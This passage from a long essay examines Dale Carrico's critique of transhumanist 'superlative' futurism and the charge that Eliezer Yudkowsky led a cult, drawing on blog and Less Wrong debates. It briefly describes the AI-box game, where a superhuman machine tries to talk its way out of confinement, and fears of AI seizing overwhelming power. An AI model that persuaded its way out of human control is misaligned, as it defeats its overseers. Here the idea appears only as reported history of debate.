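"Superlative" was Carrico's word for talk that exaggerates a real technology into a promise of god-like powers. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised a British research council on nanotechnology, described the same idea in a blog post that Carrico quoted with delight. Jones said such talk begins with something interesting, like slow progress against the diseases of ageing, then skips the problems it might soon cause and goes straight to the most radical projection.

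Carrico's *A Superlative Schema* (2007) matches three traditional attributes of God with three futurist goals, and each goal with the ordinary human work he thinks it displaces. "Supercapacitation" is his term for vastly increased personal powers, which often means an enormously long life. The examples in the last column come from Carrico's *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), published in the philosophy journal *Existenz*.

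| Attribute of God | Futurist goal | Work it displaces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Science and other well-founded belief | Network security, usable software |
| Omnipotence | Supercapacitation, often superlongevity | Public health, and healthcare that people consent to | Medical research, access to care |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Shared wealth and public investment | Welfare policy |

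The argument behind the table starts with an old theological problem. A God who can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance, and a God who is both good and all-powerful is hard to reconcile with the state of the world. Carrico thinks believers cope with such impossible ideas by reducing them to something they can picture, as a child pictures God as an old man with a beard. He thinks futurists do the same when they turn omniscience into superintelligence.

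He then says that each goal draws on both of its neighbours in the table. Its emotional appeal comes from the religious idea, which futurists deny having anything to do with, and whatever definite meaning it has comes from the ordinary work, which they treat as a mere preliminary. The goal leaves out the politics of that work, such as who pays for medicine and who gets it.

In the IEET copy of *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, published a day after the original, Carrico (2007) matches omnipotence with superlongevity alone. He seems to have revised the blog version afterwards to use a broader term, which is an improvement because it also covers uploading and the enhancement of healthy people.

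The theological paradoxes add little to Carrico's argument, because a machine could be cleverer than every human being without knowing everything, and so avoid the difficulties of omniscience. Carrico admits that no technology could literally deliver the divine attributes, but he claims that the longing for them drives the futurists. He supports this claim about motives by interpreting texts, and did not interview or survey anyone.

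### How the superintelligence row works

Carrico thought software posed some real dangers, because malicious programs were spreading through networks and armed forces were automating their weapons. He wanted international conventions on automated weapons, joint policing of malware and an end to secret military budgets.

In his account, Singularitarians turn these worries into a larger one about a single machine that will either enslave everybody or solve all their problems. The remedy changes from treaties and budgets, which citizens can argue about, to a race in which a few very clever people must build the good machine before somebody else builds a bad one. Citizens have no obvious part in that race. Carrico feared that this story would draw public money away from more urgent needs. He also borrowed Lanier's complaint that programmers who dream of thinking machines write software that overrules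 its users.

Carrico also pressed the institute's supporters to define their terms. When Michael Anissimov, whom he described as one of its directors, defended its work on "Friendly" AI, Carrico asked him to define the term in a sentence or two, and to define "intelligence" as well. He asked how many dimensions smartness has and how they relate to one another. He thought people who wanted more intelligence in the world should look at what humans already achieve by cooperating. A basic income, he added, would give more of them time to cooperate.

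The questions about intelligence were fair, but the intelligence row doesn't describe the institute well. The idea of an intelligence explosion did not come from worries about computer viruses, and a treaty on malware would do nothing about it. The longevity row is more convincing, because people who want to abolish ageing do start from medicine.

The row for benevolence fits the institute even worse. Carrico matches God's goodness with material plenty, but after 2002 the institute mainly feared a machine with immense knowledge and power and no goodness. He knew about this fear and made fun of it, but his schema has no place for it. Like the comparison with the Rapture, the schema describes Kurzweil better than it describes Yudkowsky.

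### The politics of a chosen future

Carrico said that his critique was ultimately about democracy, not technology. He defined democracy as the idea that people should have a say in the public decisions that affect them. *Superlative Church* (2007) explains why he thought futurist groups were bad for it. Enthusiasm for one particular future holds such a group together. If members' identities depend on that future, they will take doubts about it as personal attacks, and the group cannot change its mind without risking its survival.

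He found evidence of this in how little the vision had changed. In "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler that transhumanists loved, a man called Jack says the Singularity will bring problems nobody can imagine. He then describes the future in detail, including immortality, a headband for talking to your computer, and tiny machines that will turn an asteroid into mansions. Carrico thought futurists had been repeating Jack's list ever since. Jones agreed that they had one fixed vision and that it was beginning to look dated.

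However, an unchanged wish list is weak evidence of dogma. Physicists have wanted fusion power since the 1950s, and they still want it because they don't have it yet. The institute had also changed its mind about superhuman AI, the most important item on the list.

Carrico's *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008) lists six dangers. Talk of "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and of accelerating change gives people an excuse to bypass democratic politics. The interest in security and robotics helps justify military research. The apocalyptic imagery resembles the fearmongering of authoritarian governments, and the wish to "save the world" resembles the old imperial belief in a civilising burden. Contempt for majority opinion supports rule by experts. Finally, words like "innovation" and "competitiveness" present a business outlook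 as neutral description.

A commenter on the post objected that people could misuse any warning in this way, including those about global warming, and challenged Carrico to name transhumanists who advocated bypassing democracy. The request was reasonable, because Carrico names nobody in the post.

Elsewhere on the blog, Carrico had attacked a metaphor by Roko, the blogger whose deleted post later became notorious. Roko had compared transhumanists to the lookout in the crow's nest of the ship of society. Carrico took this as a claim to lead, but a lookout only reports what he sees and doesn't steer. Hughes described Singularitarians as thinking governments too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe, which supports the charge of elitism better than anything in Carrico's list.

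Carrico called these effects "more structural than intentional" and did not accuse most futurists of wanting them. When Anissimov took offence and said he was an ardent democrat, Carrico said he was inclined to believe him. Carrico did think the movement contained real authoritarians, but he thought its ways of talking attracted them and would do harm even without them. Blaming structure rather than intent makes his argument fairer to individuals but harder to test. A structural effect ought to show up somewhere, perhaps in a research budget or a law, and Carrico offered no case in which the institute had influenced either.

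### Faith in its proper place

Carrico described himself as a cheerful atheist, but unlike many people who made the Rapture joke, he did not think religion foolish. He held that scientific, moral, aesthetic, political and other kinds of belief each have their own standards. A faith can give people beauty and companionship, and he did not object to people having faith in robots if they admitted it was faith. He objected when they presented it as science or offered it as policy.

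Carrico explained this most clearly in a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, who had said that he could believe in Santa Claus and still agree with Carrico about politics. Carrico answered that of course he could, but that the trouble would begin if Prisco wanted schools to teach Santa science or wrote policy papers recommending elf toymaking as the cure for global poverty.

This is a better argument than the bare comparison with religion, but it leaves open the main question of whether claims about superhuman AI are articles of faith or uncertain forecasts with reasons behind them. Only the latter belong in a policy paper, and telling which they are requires examining the reasons.

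### The 2013 article

By 2013 Carrico had widened his critique, and *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* is aimed mainly at what he calls mainstream futurology, meaning the trend-spotting of think tanks, advertisers and development banks. He sees the transhumanists as an exaggerated version of this. He argues that an anti-ageing cream and a plan to upload one's mind both sell an escape from the body, and that the upload plan differs only in promising more. The paper names Bostrom and the extropian philosopher Max More, and mentions Friendly AI, but it does not name the institute or use the phrase "Robot Cult".

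In the article, Carrico argues that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular tools that help some people and harm or bore others. He thinks it therefore makes no sense to be "for" technology, or to say that it is accelerating when some lines of research speed up while others stall. He also argues that progress is always towards some end, and that people who praise it without naming the end are usually hiding a disagreement. One of his examples is "enhancement". Training that makes someone a better athlete keeps them from doing other things, and whether the result is an improvement depends on whom you ask.

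Carrico also distinguishes "futurity" from "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many different people are still arguing about what to do. The Future is one group's hopes and fears projected forward as though the argument were over. He takes this from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought of power as what people have when they act together. In her view, a device that multiplies what one person can do does not make that person politically freer.

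Carrico is just as critical of conservatives who want to ban enhancement in the name of human nature. He thinks they defend an imaginary past, much as transhumanists promote an imaginary future, and that both would impose one idea of a proper human being on everyone else.

Carrico is more careful about people's feelings in the article than on his blog. He grants that what looks to a critic like close reading may feel like "hate speech" to a member of the subculture. He asks whether one should read Bostrom's papers simply as philosophy, or also as promotion for a movement that Bostrom had helped to organise. It seems reasonable to read them as both, as long as their arguments are still judged as philosophy, because a paper that promotes a movement can still contain a sound argument.

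### Ten points from "Utilitarian"

In October 2007 the commenter "Utilitarian", who had denied that the movement had an infallible leader, summarised Carrico's case in ten points and answered each. It is the most useful reply Carrico received, partly because it concedes so much.

"Utilitarian" fully agreed that some of the rhetoric referred to things that would almost certainly never exist, such as literal immortality or an economy without scarcity. He also agreed that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics and that transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism. He said that Goertzel and another AI developer, Peter Voss, had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". He expected major technologies to come mostly from ordinary corporations, universities and governments. Libertarian dogmatists annoyed him too, but he was not a libertarian and did not see how an attack on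 them applied to his own views about AI.

"Utilitarian" thought that two of his disagreements with Carrico were not about the facts of technology. Carrico cared more about present problems, while "Utilitarian" accepted Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk matters most because so many future lives depend on it. Some of Carrico's complaints also seemed to him to be about people who valued democracy only for its results.

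He was less sure about the politics of ageing research. Carrico thought that talk of greatly extended lives provoked hostility and brought quack remedies to mind. "Utilitarian" replied that this was an empirical question, that campaigners had changed research priorities for cancer and HIV, and that a radical demand can make a modest one look moderate.

The other points concerned AI. Carrico clearly thought superhuman AI less likely than "Utilitarian" did, but "Utilitarian" had already lowered his estimate to account for the field's poor record and computer scientists' doubts, and he saw no new argument for lowering it again. The claim that fear of AI was an inflated fear of malware "totally baffles me", he wrote, because a virus is not an agent with goals. He also saw nothing mystical in the idea that a machine might go through a period of rapid self-improvement.

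He granted that the movement resembled religion in some ways. But people take homeopathic pills and antibiotics for similar reasons, he argued, and only antibiotics cure infections. The case about AI therefore had to be judged on its substance, which he thought was vastly better than that of any religion. He later suggested doing this by paying for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those climate scientists had conducted.

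Carrico's answers were uneven. He said he had no objection to democratic discussion of existential risks, only to the war-on-terror tone it had taken on. He replied that science fiction connects fears of malware and superintelligence all the time, and that malware was the closest the Singularitarians ever came to a real problem. He would not discuss whether or when superintelligence might arrive until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant. But he then estimated what was technically possible himself, saying that two routes to advanced AI, the accidental evolution of computer viruses and deliberate construction, both had a probability close to zero.

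### Prisco, Anissimov and a hostile ally

In the comments on *Superlative Church*, Prisco accused Carrico of bigotry and compared Carrico's "RobotGodphobia" with homophobia. He said that some political movements had shut out gay people because of their private lives, and that Carrico wanted to shut out transhumanists because of private beliefs that had nothing to do with politics. He acknowledged that the suffering was not remotely comparable and that Carrico had no power to discriminate against him.

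Carrico, who is gay, called the analogy "wildly inappropriate". The analogy fails because transhumanism includes beliefs about medicine and machines that could be false and could affect policy, while being gay is not a belief. Carrico pointed out that hopes and fears about medical immortality were already distorting debates about genetic medicine, and that people were fighting over whether public money for "nanotechnology" should go to existing research or to grander visions.

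Prisco also complained, with reason, about Carrico's manners. Carrico had predicted that people with a futurist identity would hear criticism as persecution. But he called them Robot Cultists while criticising them, and most people take name-calling badly whatever their identity, so their anger is poor evidence for his theory.

In 2007 Anissimov denied that most transhumanists were strongly attached to particular outcomes, and he advised any who were to drop the attachment at once. He later quoted Carrico's three terms, superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance, and wrote, "I openly embrace these goals." He called them a perfect summary of what people wanted and needed. Achieving them would be very hard, he said, but was "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and avoided nuclear war and dictatorship. He said there was no guarantee that it would happen in his lifetime,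 but he saw no reason not to try.

Carrico had invented the list as an insult, so it counts in the schema's favour that Anissimov, a prominent transhumanist, recognised himself in it. In reply, Carrico denied that the three were goals. He said that the thought that people may one day live for thousands of years does not help anyone working on a particular disease, and that saying you want such a thing only signals which group you belong to. He also argued that if superlongevity just means better medicine, nearly everyone already favours it and no movement is necessary, but if it means something else, its advocates cannot claim the credibility of medicine.

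A writer at The New Atlantis, a journal that has long objected to transhumanism, called one of Carrico's rants "pretty much spot-on". In it, Carrico said that almost everyone would like to live in paradise, but that few are foolish enough to think it will appear if they clap louder. The writer still advised him to drop the phrase "Robot Cultists", arguing that transhumanists cared more about improving the human body than about robots, that the cult comparison was mostly wrong, and that constantly repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as the people he was mocking.

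The comments under the article show how hard it was to say what the supposed cult believed. One reader insisted that AI was basic to the transhumanist project, because only a superhuman mind could deliver the rest. A supporter of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, replied that AI was a delusion and that he could do without it. According to the first reader, Wikipedia credited this supporter with coining the word "singularitarian".

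An anonymous commenter under *A Superlative Schema* had noticed a related problem. If "Robot Cultist" covers everyone who thinks human-level AI is possible, likely within the century and very important, it includes people who show no sign of cultish behaviour. Carrico never clearly separated the belief from the behaviour, so readers learn little from a label that fits both a guru's disciple and a computer scientist with an unusual forecast.

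### Can the critique avoid technical questions?

Carrico said that his critique could be valid whether or not superhuman AI arrived. He wrote that he had never claimed to be certain that it would not arrive, and that his critique had never depended on such a claim. Part of the critique is valid either way, because a group can be too attached to its favourite future even if that future is coming, and people should have a say in decisions about AI whether it turns out to be powerful or disappointing.

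Carrico's complaint about distraction is different, as his best parody shows. Roko had argued that even an uncertain danger deserves a contingency plan. Carrico responded by inventing Professor Zed, who is making a deadly "goofog" in an underground jungle laboratory. Suppose the goofog has a 5% chance of killing a billion people, and a billion dollars would certainly stop it. The expected toll is 50 million, so the cost is $20 per life saved. If donors hesitate, the fund-raiser can increase the possible toll to five billion, which lowers the cost to $4 per life.

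The goofog parody is a good warning against made-up numbers. But the same arithmetic applies to real dangers, and goofog fails because there is no reason to believe in it. The parody therefore works against the institute only if the institute had no better reason for its own fear, which is a question about machines. Carrico exempted climate change from his attack on apocalyptic talk. Yet many of his six dangers could apply to climate campaigners, who speak of an emergency and often trust experts over majorities. The obvious defence of the campaigners is a technical one, that the science is sound.

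The anonymous commenter gave a healthcare example in which a five-year-old has 75 years left to live and a 50-year-old has 30. Measured in years, saving the child is worth two and a half times as much. If the child also has a 10% chance of living another 1,000 years thanks to future medicine, the child's expected remaining life is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 75, or 167.5 years, and the ratio rises to about 5.6. Dismissing the 10% as absurd also requires a view about future medicine. Carrico replied that he had nothing against foresight as long as it grew out of present problems and reflected many people's perspectives, which is sensible advice but does not provide a probability to use in the calculation.

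### The forecast of 2007 and AI in 2026

In his one dated forecast, on 24 October 2007, Carrico wrote that in twenty years people would still find "Robot Gods" only on the science-fiction shelves. The twenty years are nearly over, and nobody has built anything like a god. But AI systems now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same post he guessed that Drexler was more likely to be remembered than Yudkowsky, which also looks wrong.

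In his 2013 article, Carrico argued that faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI than a growing pile of abacuses. He was right that hardware is not enough, since modern systems also needed new ways of learning from data. But those methods work as well as they do because they use enormous amounts of computing power, so futurists had good reason to follow improvements in chips.

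Progress in AI most weakens his claim that superintelligence is not the sort of thing anyone achieves. He is still right if the word means omniscience, and "Utilitarian" would have agreed with him. But if it means a machine that does most intellectual work better than people, it is now an ordinary goal in the sense that Carrico denied. Engineers divide it into tasks, measure their systems' performance on them, and raise money on the results. The other two goals have not changed in this way. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, and scarcity remains. Carrico treated the three as one fantasy, but they have turned out to be separable.

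The dilemma Carrico put to Anissimov has held up better. Most of the progress in AI came from ordinary research at companies and universities, and nobody had to join a movement to contribute. Carrico had also written that if superhuman AI were ever feasible, only "corporate-militarists" would have the resources and permission to build it. The phrase is crude, but very large companies did build the strongest systems. "Utilitarian" had also thought that corporate or military projects might build it first, and hoped that published research on the dangers would make them more careful. Carrico wanted people to prepare by organising against militarism and demanding international controls on automated weapons.

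## The founder's authority and self-image

Carrico's main charge was political, but other critics thought the main problem was Yudkowsky himself. They saw him as a charismatic leader, someone people believe because of who he is, regardless of the merit of his arguments. They cited what Yudkowsky wrote about himself and how his readers behaved towards him.

### What Yudkowsky said about himself

On an early autobiographical page, Yudkowsky wrote that he could save the world because "I'm the only one who can make the effort". One Less Wrong reader later called this an inflated sense of his own importance. Another explained that Yudkowsky had based the claim on his high scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and on his work studying AI. Watkins complains that Yudkowsky takes "great pains" in his autobiography to present himself as an extremely clever boy. In Watkins's summary,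 Yudkowsky outsmarted his teachers until some form of burnout at 11 ended his ordinary schooling.

Yudkowsky now tells visitors to his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Some of the Sequences also correct his younger self. In one essay he admits he believed that as a child he had been more intelligent than his parents, and realised only in his twenties that this was impossible. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls that he persuaded another would-be AI builder of the danger, and the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky calls this a trap. When he saw in 2002 that his own designs would have been lethal, he thought it would be too proud to say that he too had almost destroyed the world, because it would confirm his importance when he ought to feel foolish.

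Yudkowsky continued to make grand statements after 2001. By 2010 he had explained what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would be responsible for "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". Yudkowsky added that he did not then know of anyone who could take over the project.

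These are ordinary succession plans, except that the job is saving the planet. The stakes came from Yudkowsky's theory. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he argued that a self-improving AI might rise to overwhelming power in a week, and that his case would hold even if it took two years. He thought that, by default, researchers with "shallow insights" would build it, and its values might drift until it became clever enough to lock them in permanently. If this is right, and hardly anyone is working on a safe alternative, the few people doing so matter enormously. A critic therefore has to attack the theory or Yudkowsky's fitness for the task.

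Yudkowsky's fitness was hard to check. The article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on RationalWiki, a skeptics' wiki, describes how he tested the idea that a superhuman machine could talk its way out of confinement. He played the machine, and another person played the jailer. He said he had won the first games, but he would not publish the conversations. Because nobody else could inspect them, the reported wins did more for his reputation than for his argument.

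### Jokes and admiration

In 2009 Less Wrong users wrote a thread of "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts", modelled on the internet tall tales about the actor Chuck Norris. In one, a Möbius strip, a loop with only one side, attacks Yudkowsky, and he beats it to death with the other side. People who think their leader infallible don't usually joke about it, but the thread does show that Yudkowsky was at the centre of the site. In March 2011 someone wrote a post to mark that he had passed 100,000 points of karma, the votes for a user's writing minus the votes against it.

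Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays have self-mocking titles like "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "My Best and Worst Mistake", though their index, LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, refers to a "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003, which sounds like the life of a saint. *Taking Ideas Seriously*, a Less Wrong post about acting on one's beliefs, unironically credits Yudkowsky and Vassar with "something of an aura".

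In 2007 a hostile commenter on Carrico's blog recalled a more worrying case from the SL4 mailing list. In 2004 Michael Wilson, then an insider, had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. The institute had since taught him to be more careful, and the commenter said nobody on the list found his confession odd.

"Utilitarian" agreed that an amateur had practically no chance of building such a machine over Christmas, but he did not think anyone at the institute was indispensable. He wrote that the institute would succeed only if it attracted a large share of the world's best minds, and that Yudkowsky's later contributions would then be relatively unimportant. The commenter asked "Utilitarian" whether he realised how much like "cultspeak" this sounded. The comparison seems unfair, because a guru's followers do not normally plan for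 him to become unimportant.

### The defence of 2009

Yudkowsky answered the charge in *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009). He began with the worry that he could not see into his readers' minds to tell whether they agreed with him because he made sense. They came from a crowd proud of its independence and would have denied worshipping him even if they did.

Then Yudkowsky started reading Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and found people accusing its owner, Paul Graham, in exactly the same tone. Graham, a rich essayist who funded new companies, asked his readers for no donations and was not trying to save the world. Yet his accusers compared the long hours of company founders to the sleep deprivation that cults use, and said he asked founders to move to the San Francisco Bay Area to separate them from their families. Yudkowsky found this absurd. He concluded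 that such accusations had more to do with how nonconformists behave in groups than with any risk of a cult.

Yudkowsky thinks nonconformists behave this way because they have mistaken ordinary praise for a symptom of cult membership. He calls Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he has ever read, and says he knows people who would never let themselves think that about a book, because to them it would mean they had joined a cult. But Hofstadter has no cult, and plenty of people love a book that much. Yudkowsky imagines a library where the other visitors loudly announce that they are choosing different books from his, and gasp when a teenager takes one he recommends. He says the suspicion is also contagious. When he voted down a mistaken comment of Graham's, he could not help noticing that he was voting against Graham.

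Graham's example shows that a popular essayist with a forum can attract the charge without deserving it, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. But Yudkowsky's own list of differences includes much of what worried his critics. He asked for money and thought the world was at stake. He began to suspect that "not a single thing more" than discomfort with admiration was behind the accusations against him, but the comparison with Graham cannot prove that.

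One commenter mentioned a picture of Yudkowsky in monk's robes, his stories about rituals like those of the Freemasons, and phrases such as "the Bayesian conspiracy". The commenter enjoyed these as jokes, but told him that "if you're trying to not look like a cult, then you're doing it wrong". Another reader replied that any odd and passionate group will look like a cult, and that a group that took extreme care not to look like one would be protesting too much.

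### The challenge of August 2010

In August 2010 a Less Wrong user called multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics, published a series of posts criticising the institute. He argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that when people find a speaker's claims incredible, they also think less of the speaker's cause. He had met many clever people in graduate school, and most who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him. The meteorite remark would look to them like a bid for status. He concluded that Yudkowsky was making a catastrophe more likely by saying such things, whether or not they were true. Multifoliaterose thought donations to the institute probably did more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold them until its staff took more care.

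His evidence about audiences was weak because it came from his own acquaintances. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, thought its overall effect on the cause was positive. As multifoliaterose understood him, Vassar believed that anyone who lost interest because of such remarks was too irrational to be useful. Multifoliaterose invited Vassar to correct any misunderstanding. If there was none, Vassar's view was a bad sign, because a group that reasons this way can dismiss every critic it offends.

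A commenter called JRMayne thought Yudkowsky was claiming to be the most important person in human history. JRMayne considered this so badly mistaken that the institute was unlikely to be productive, and would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped saying such things, because Yudkowsky would still believe them. This is a problem for multifoliaterose's remedy of better public relations, which would only have hidden from donors something that JRMayne thought they should know.

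Yudkowsky replied to JRMayne without disputing the description. Multifoliaterose asked Yudkowsky for a disclaimer, got no answer, and wrote *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). He argued that people do what makes them feel good, so they accept evidence that flatters them, and that being proud of doubting themselves gives them some consolation when the evidence is unflattering. He thought such pride was their only protection, whereas Yudkowsky had told readers to take no pride in confessing their biases.

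The Less Wrong user multifoliaterose wrote partly from experience, because in high school he had believed that God had planned for him to save the human race. He argued that nobody has good reason to think himself the most important person in history until he has visibly changed the fate of humanity, and that anyone who thinks so now suffers from "extreme delusions of grandeur". Most people he knew outside Less Wrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought Yudkowsky had such delusions. The site reminded him of the admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who also called their beliefs rational. He thought Less Wrong was considerably more rational than Rand's movement but saw "unsettling parallels". After another user pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities, he added that he was now much less sure that Yudkowsky thought himself the most important person in history.

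### "Forbidden conclusions"

Yudkowsky saw "a certain humor" in the idea that his delusions of importance were terrible because they might destroy the world. He said that success was not assured and that he did not think he was the protagonist, because the world is not a story. He mainly objected to "forbidden conclusions", arguing that if people may never believe they are saving the world, critics can reject a claim about AI merely because of what it would imply about the person making it. Another user quoted his policy of keeping his thoughts on Friendly AI "to the object level" and not worrying about how important they made him.

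A commenter argued that if the world is in danger, Friendly AI is possible and would help, and most people's work does nothing to save the world, then someone whose work contributes to Friendly AI is right to think it matters more than most people's work. The argument assumes nothing else about the person. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical ability, but that even a small contribution would be enough for the conclusion. Multifoliaterose agreed with almost all of this. He added that a researcher also depends on farmers, plumbers and teachers, so one should hesitate to give one person too much credit.

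This is a good reply to the diagnosis of madness, but it defends a weaker claim than the one JRMayne objected to. A person can matter more than most people without being the most important person who ever lived. The argument also assumes the contribution is positive. If Yudkowsky was driving away the people best able to help, as multifoliaterose's first post argued, he could be doing net harm however good his research was. His point about forbidden conclusions does not answer that objection.

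Multifoliaterose then weakened his own case by putting the chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in playing a critical role in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wished the laws of argument let him declare that his opponent had blown himself up.

Other users explained how extreme the number was. One imagined a machine that always prints a 1 if a certain claim is true, and prints a 0 or a 1 at random if it is false. If the claim is false, the chance of thirty 1s in a row is one in 2³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion. Seeing thirty 1s should therefore bring someone who started at one in a billion to roughly even odds. Someone who would be convinced after far fewer 1s didn't really think the chance was one in a billion.

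Another user roughly estimated the probability at one in 10,000 or higher, then allowed for doubt about which estimate was right. If multifoliaterose's figure of one in a billion has a 90% chance of being right and the higher one has a 10% chance, the overall probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times his estimate, which is embarrassing because he had just accused someone else of overconfidence. But even one in 100,000 is a small chance, and the meteorite remark gives a rather different impression.

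One reader who had once been a Singularitarian said the post described him well. He had been attracted most by the idea that, as an AI researcher, he could be "not just a hero, but a superhero". Another reader worried less about Yudkowsky's confidence than about the institute's insularity, since universities and other established institutions were not testing its ideas. Others answered that the institute had published academic papers and ran Less Wrong jointly with Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

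Readers voted favourably on the criticism. On a later listing, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* had a net score of 28 points, and another post in the series, "Other Existential Risks", had 40. In October 2010 multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, in which he said that his concerns had been sincere but that he had ironically neglected public relations himself. This apology has about 50 points, more than either critical post. In 2014 he added notes to both earlier posts saying that the institute had changed a great deal and that his criticisms no longer applied.

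### Disagreement with Hanson and Karnofsky

Kramer and Alstad's definition of a cult requires a leader whom nobody can challenge. But in 2008 Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both wrote. Hanson doubted that a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world, because he thought innovations usually come from many places and spread through the economy. In one post he criticised what he called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism".

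Neither man persuaded the other. In 2013 the institute published the exchange as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, with the first four chapters written by Hanson. An organisation that wanted its supporters to think Yudkowsky infallible would have been very unlikely to publish it.

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was harder to answer because it concerned money and competence as well as theory. He said GiveWell did not recommend the institute partly because its people seemed to believe, without good grounds, that they were more rational than others. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he said they no more proved the writer rational than enjoyable essays about basketball would prove their writer could play. He wanted to see impressive achievements instead. This complaint challenged the basis of Yudkowsky's authority, because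 many readers trusted him about AI on the strength of his essays about thinking.

Less Wrong readers received the post warmly. One was "blown away" by it and said that the institute desperately needed to hire somebody like Karnofsky. Muehlhauser, the executive director, replied that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. He said that when he took the job and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

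Another participant, apparently an insider, asked whether the institute's people were rational in general or only good at philosophy, and suggested that someone who had kept a small business going for five years might have had better training. One commenter suggested that if the institute had ignored the basic books on running a charity, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

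Yudkowsky had also let other people manage the institute. It hired Muehlhauser as a researcher in September 2011 and soon put him in charge, although he had no management experience. A commenter who admired the decision said very few organisations would give up control to someone with so little status. But Yudkowsky remained the main source of the institute's ideas.

Karnofsky was still questioning Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation does not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so the institute's mission is to "just go do it". Criticism had helped change how the institute was run, but he still thought the job fell to his own small group.

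### Deference and the limits of the test

The record refutes the charge in its strict form. People challenged Yudkowsky on his own site, other users upvoted their posts, and he argued back. The clearest exception in these years was his deletion of Roko's post in July 2010.

But neither Hanson nor Karnofsky needed Yudkowsky's good opinion. Hanson was a professor who had started the blog himself, and Karnofsky ran an organisation whose approval the institute wanted. Their dissent shows that Yudkowsky tolerated open disagreement, but not how often ordinary readers agreed with him simply because he had said something. His own story about the library is another reason for caution. People who want to look independent may make a show of disagreeing with him about small things and still follow him on large ones.

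In the comments on the 2009 defence, one reader admitted to agreeing with Yudkowsky about nearly everything and to having read about half the books he recommended. The reader attributed this to independent thinking, but recognised that people in real cults say the same, and knew no way to solve the problem "except the hard way". Another was reading the same science-fiction novels as Yudkowsky to become as smart as he was, despite knowing from his essays that copying an expert's surface behaviour was a mistake.

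In 2010 a critic said that many users could not follow the mathematics but trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions anyway, and that many had signed up for cryonics on the advice of people like him and Hanson. Somebody replied that most people who posted on the site had not signed up and that they disagreed openly about whether cryonics was a good idea.

When a doubter asked how people far below Yudkowsky's level were supposed to judge his claims, one of his defenders answered, "Level up first." The defender said he couldn't tell which physics research was correct either, and didn't try to guess from physicists' arguments with one another. This was sensible advice for someone with years to study, but the doubter then asked about a politician who had to decide right away whether to allow an AI project. In physics, the politician could consult many independent experts. In 2010, few people had studied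 Friendly AI seriously, and many of them were close to the institute, so a newcomer who trusted the experts would largely be trusting Yudkowsky's circle.

People continued to debate Yudkowsky's authority after the Singularity Institute years. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how much weight people should give his forecasts. After a long discussion, its author decided that a second version should either defend the overall claim about deference more explicitly or drop it. One can ask the same question about any prominent expert, but the length of the discussion suggests that some people were deferring to him.

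In October 2025 the *New Statesman* still put "guru" in the title of Watkins's article, and Watkins described the blogger Scott Alexander as Yudkowsky's "disciple". Most of his evidence concerns fame and influence. He says, for example, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the Nobel Peace Prize. But Altman's admiration has not led him to obey Yudkowsky, since his company is trying to build the kind of machine that Yudkowsky says will kill everyone.

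## Private vocabulary and required reading

Yudkowsky's readers adopted many of his words as well as his opinions. In 2012 a Less Wrong user parodied their speech with the sentence "taboo that term or risk becoming mind-killed, which would be un-Bayesian". To taboo a word is to stop using it and say what you meant by it. A mind-killer is a subject, such as politics, that reliably makes people argue badly. The sentence means roughly "explain that word, or we'll argue as badly as people do about politics, and that would be irrational".

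One supporter of the institute counted this way of talking among its more cult-like features. The supporter said that followers had to absorb new concepts and terms at the deepest level of their thinking, and that supposedly nobody could understand the most important parts of the philosophy without doing so. Many of the terms came from the Sequences, so the complaint also applied to the required reading.

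### Six terms and where they came from

Most of the meanings below follow the glossary that LessWrong keeps for newcomers.

| Term | Plain meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Update | To change your beliefs when new evidence arrives | Standard in Bayesian statistics |
| Motivated cognition | Reasoning towards the conclusion you want | Psychology, often as "motivated reasoning" |
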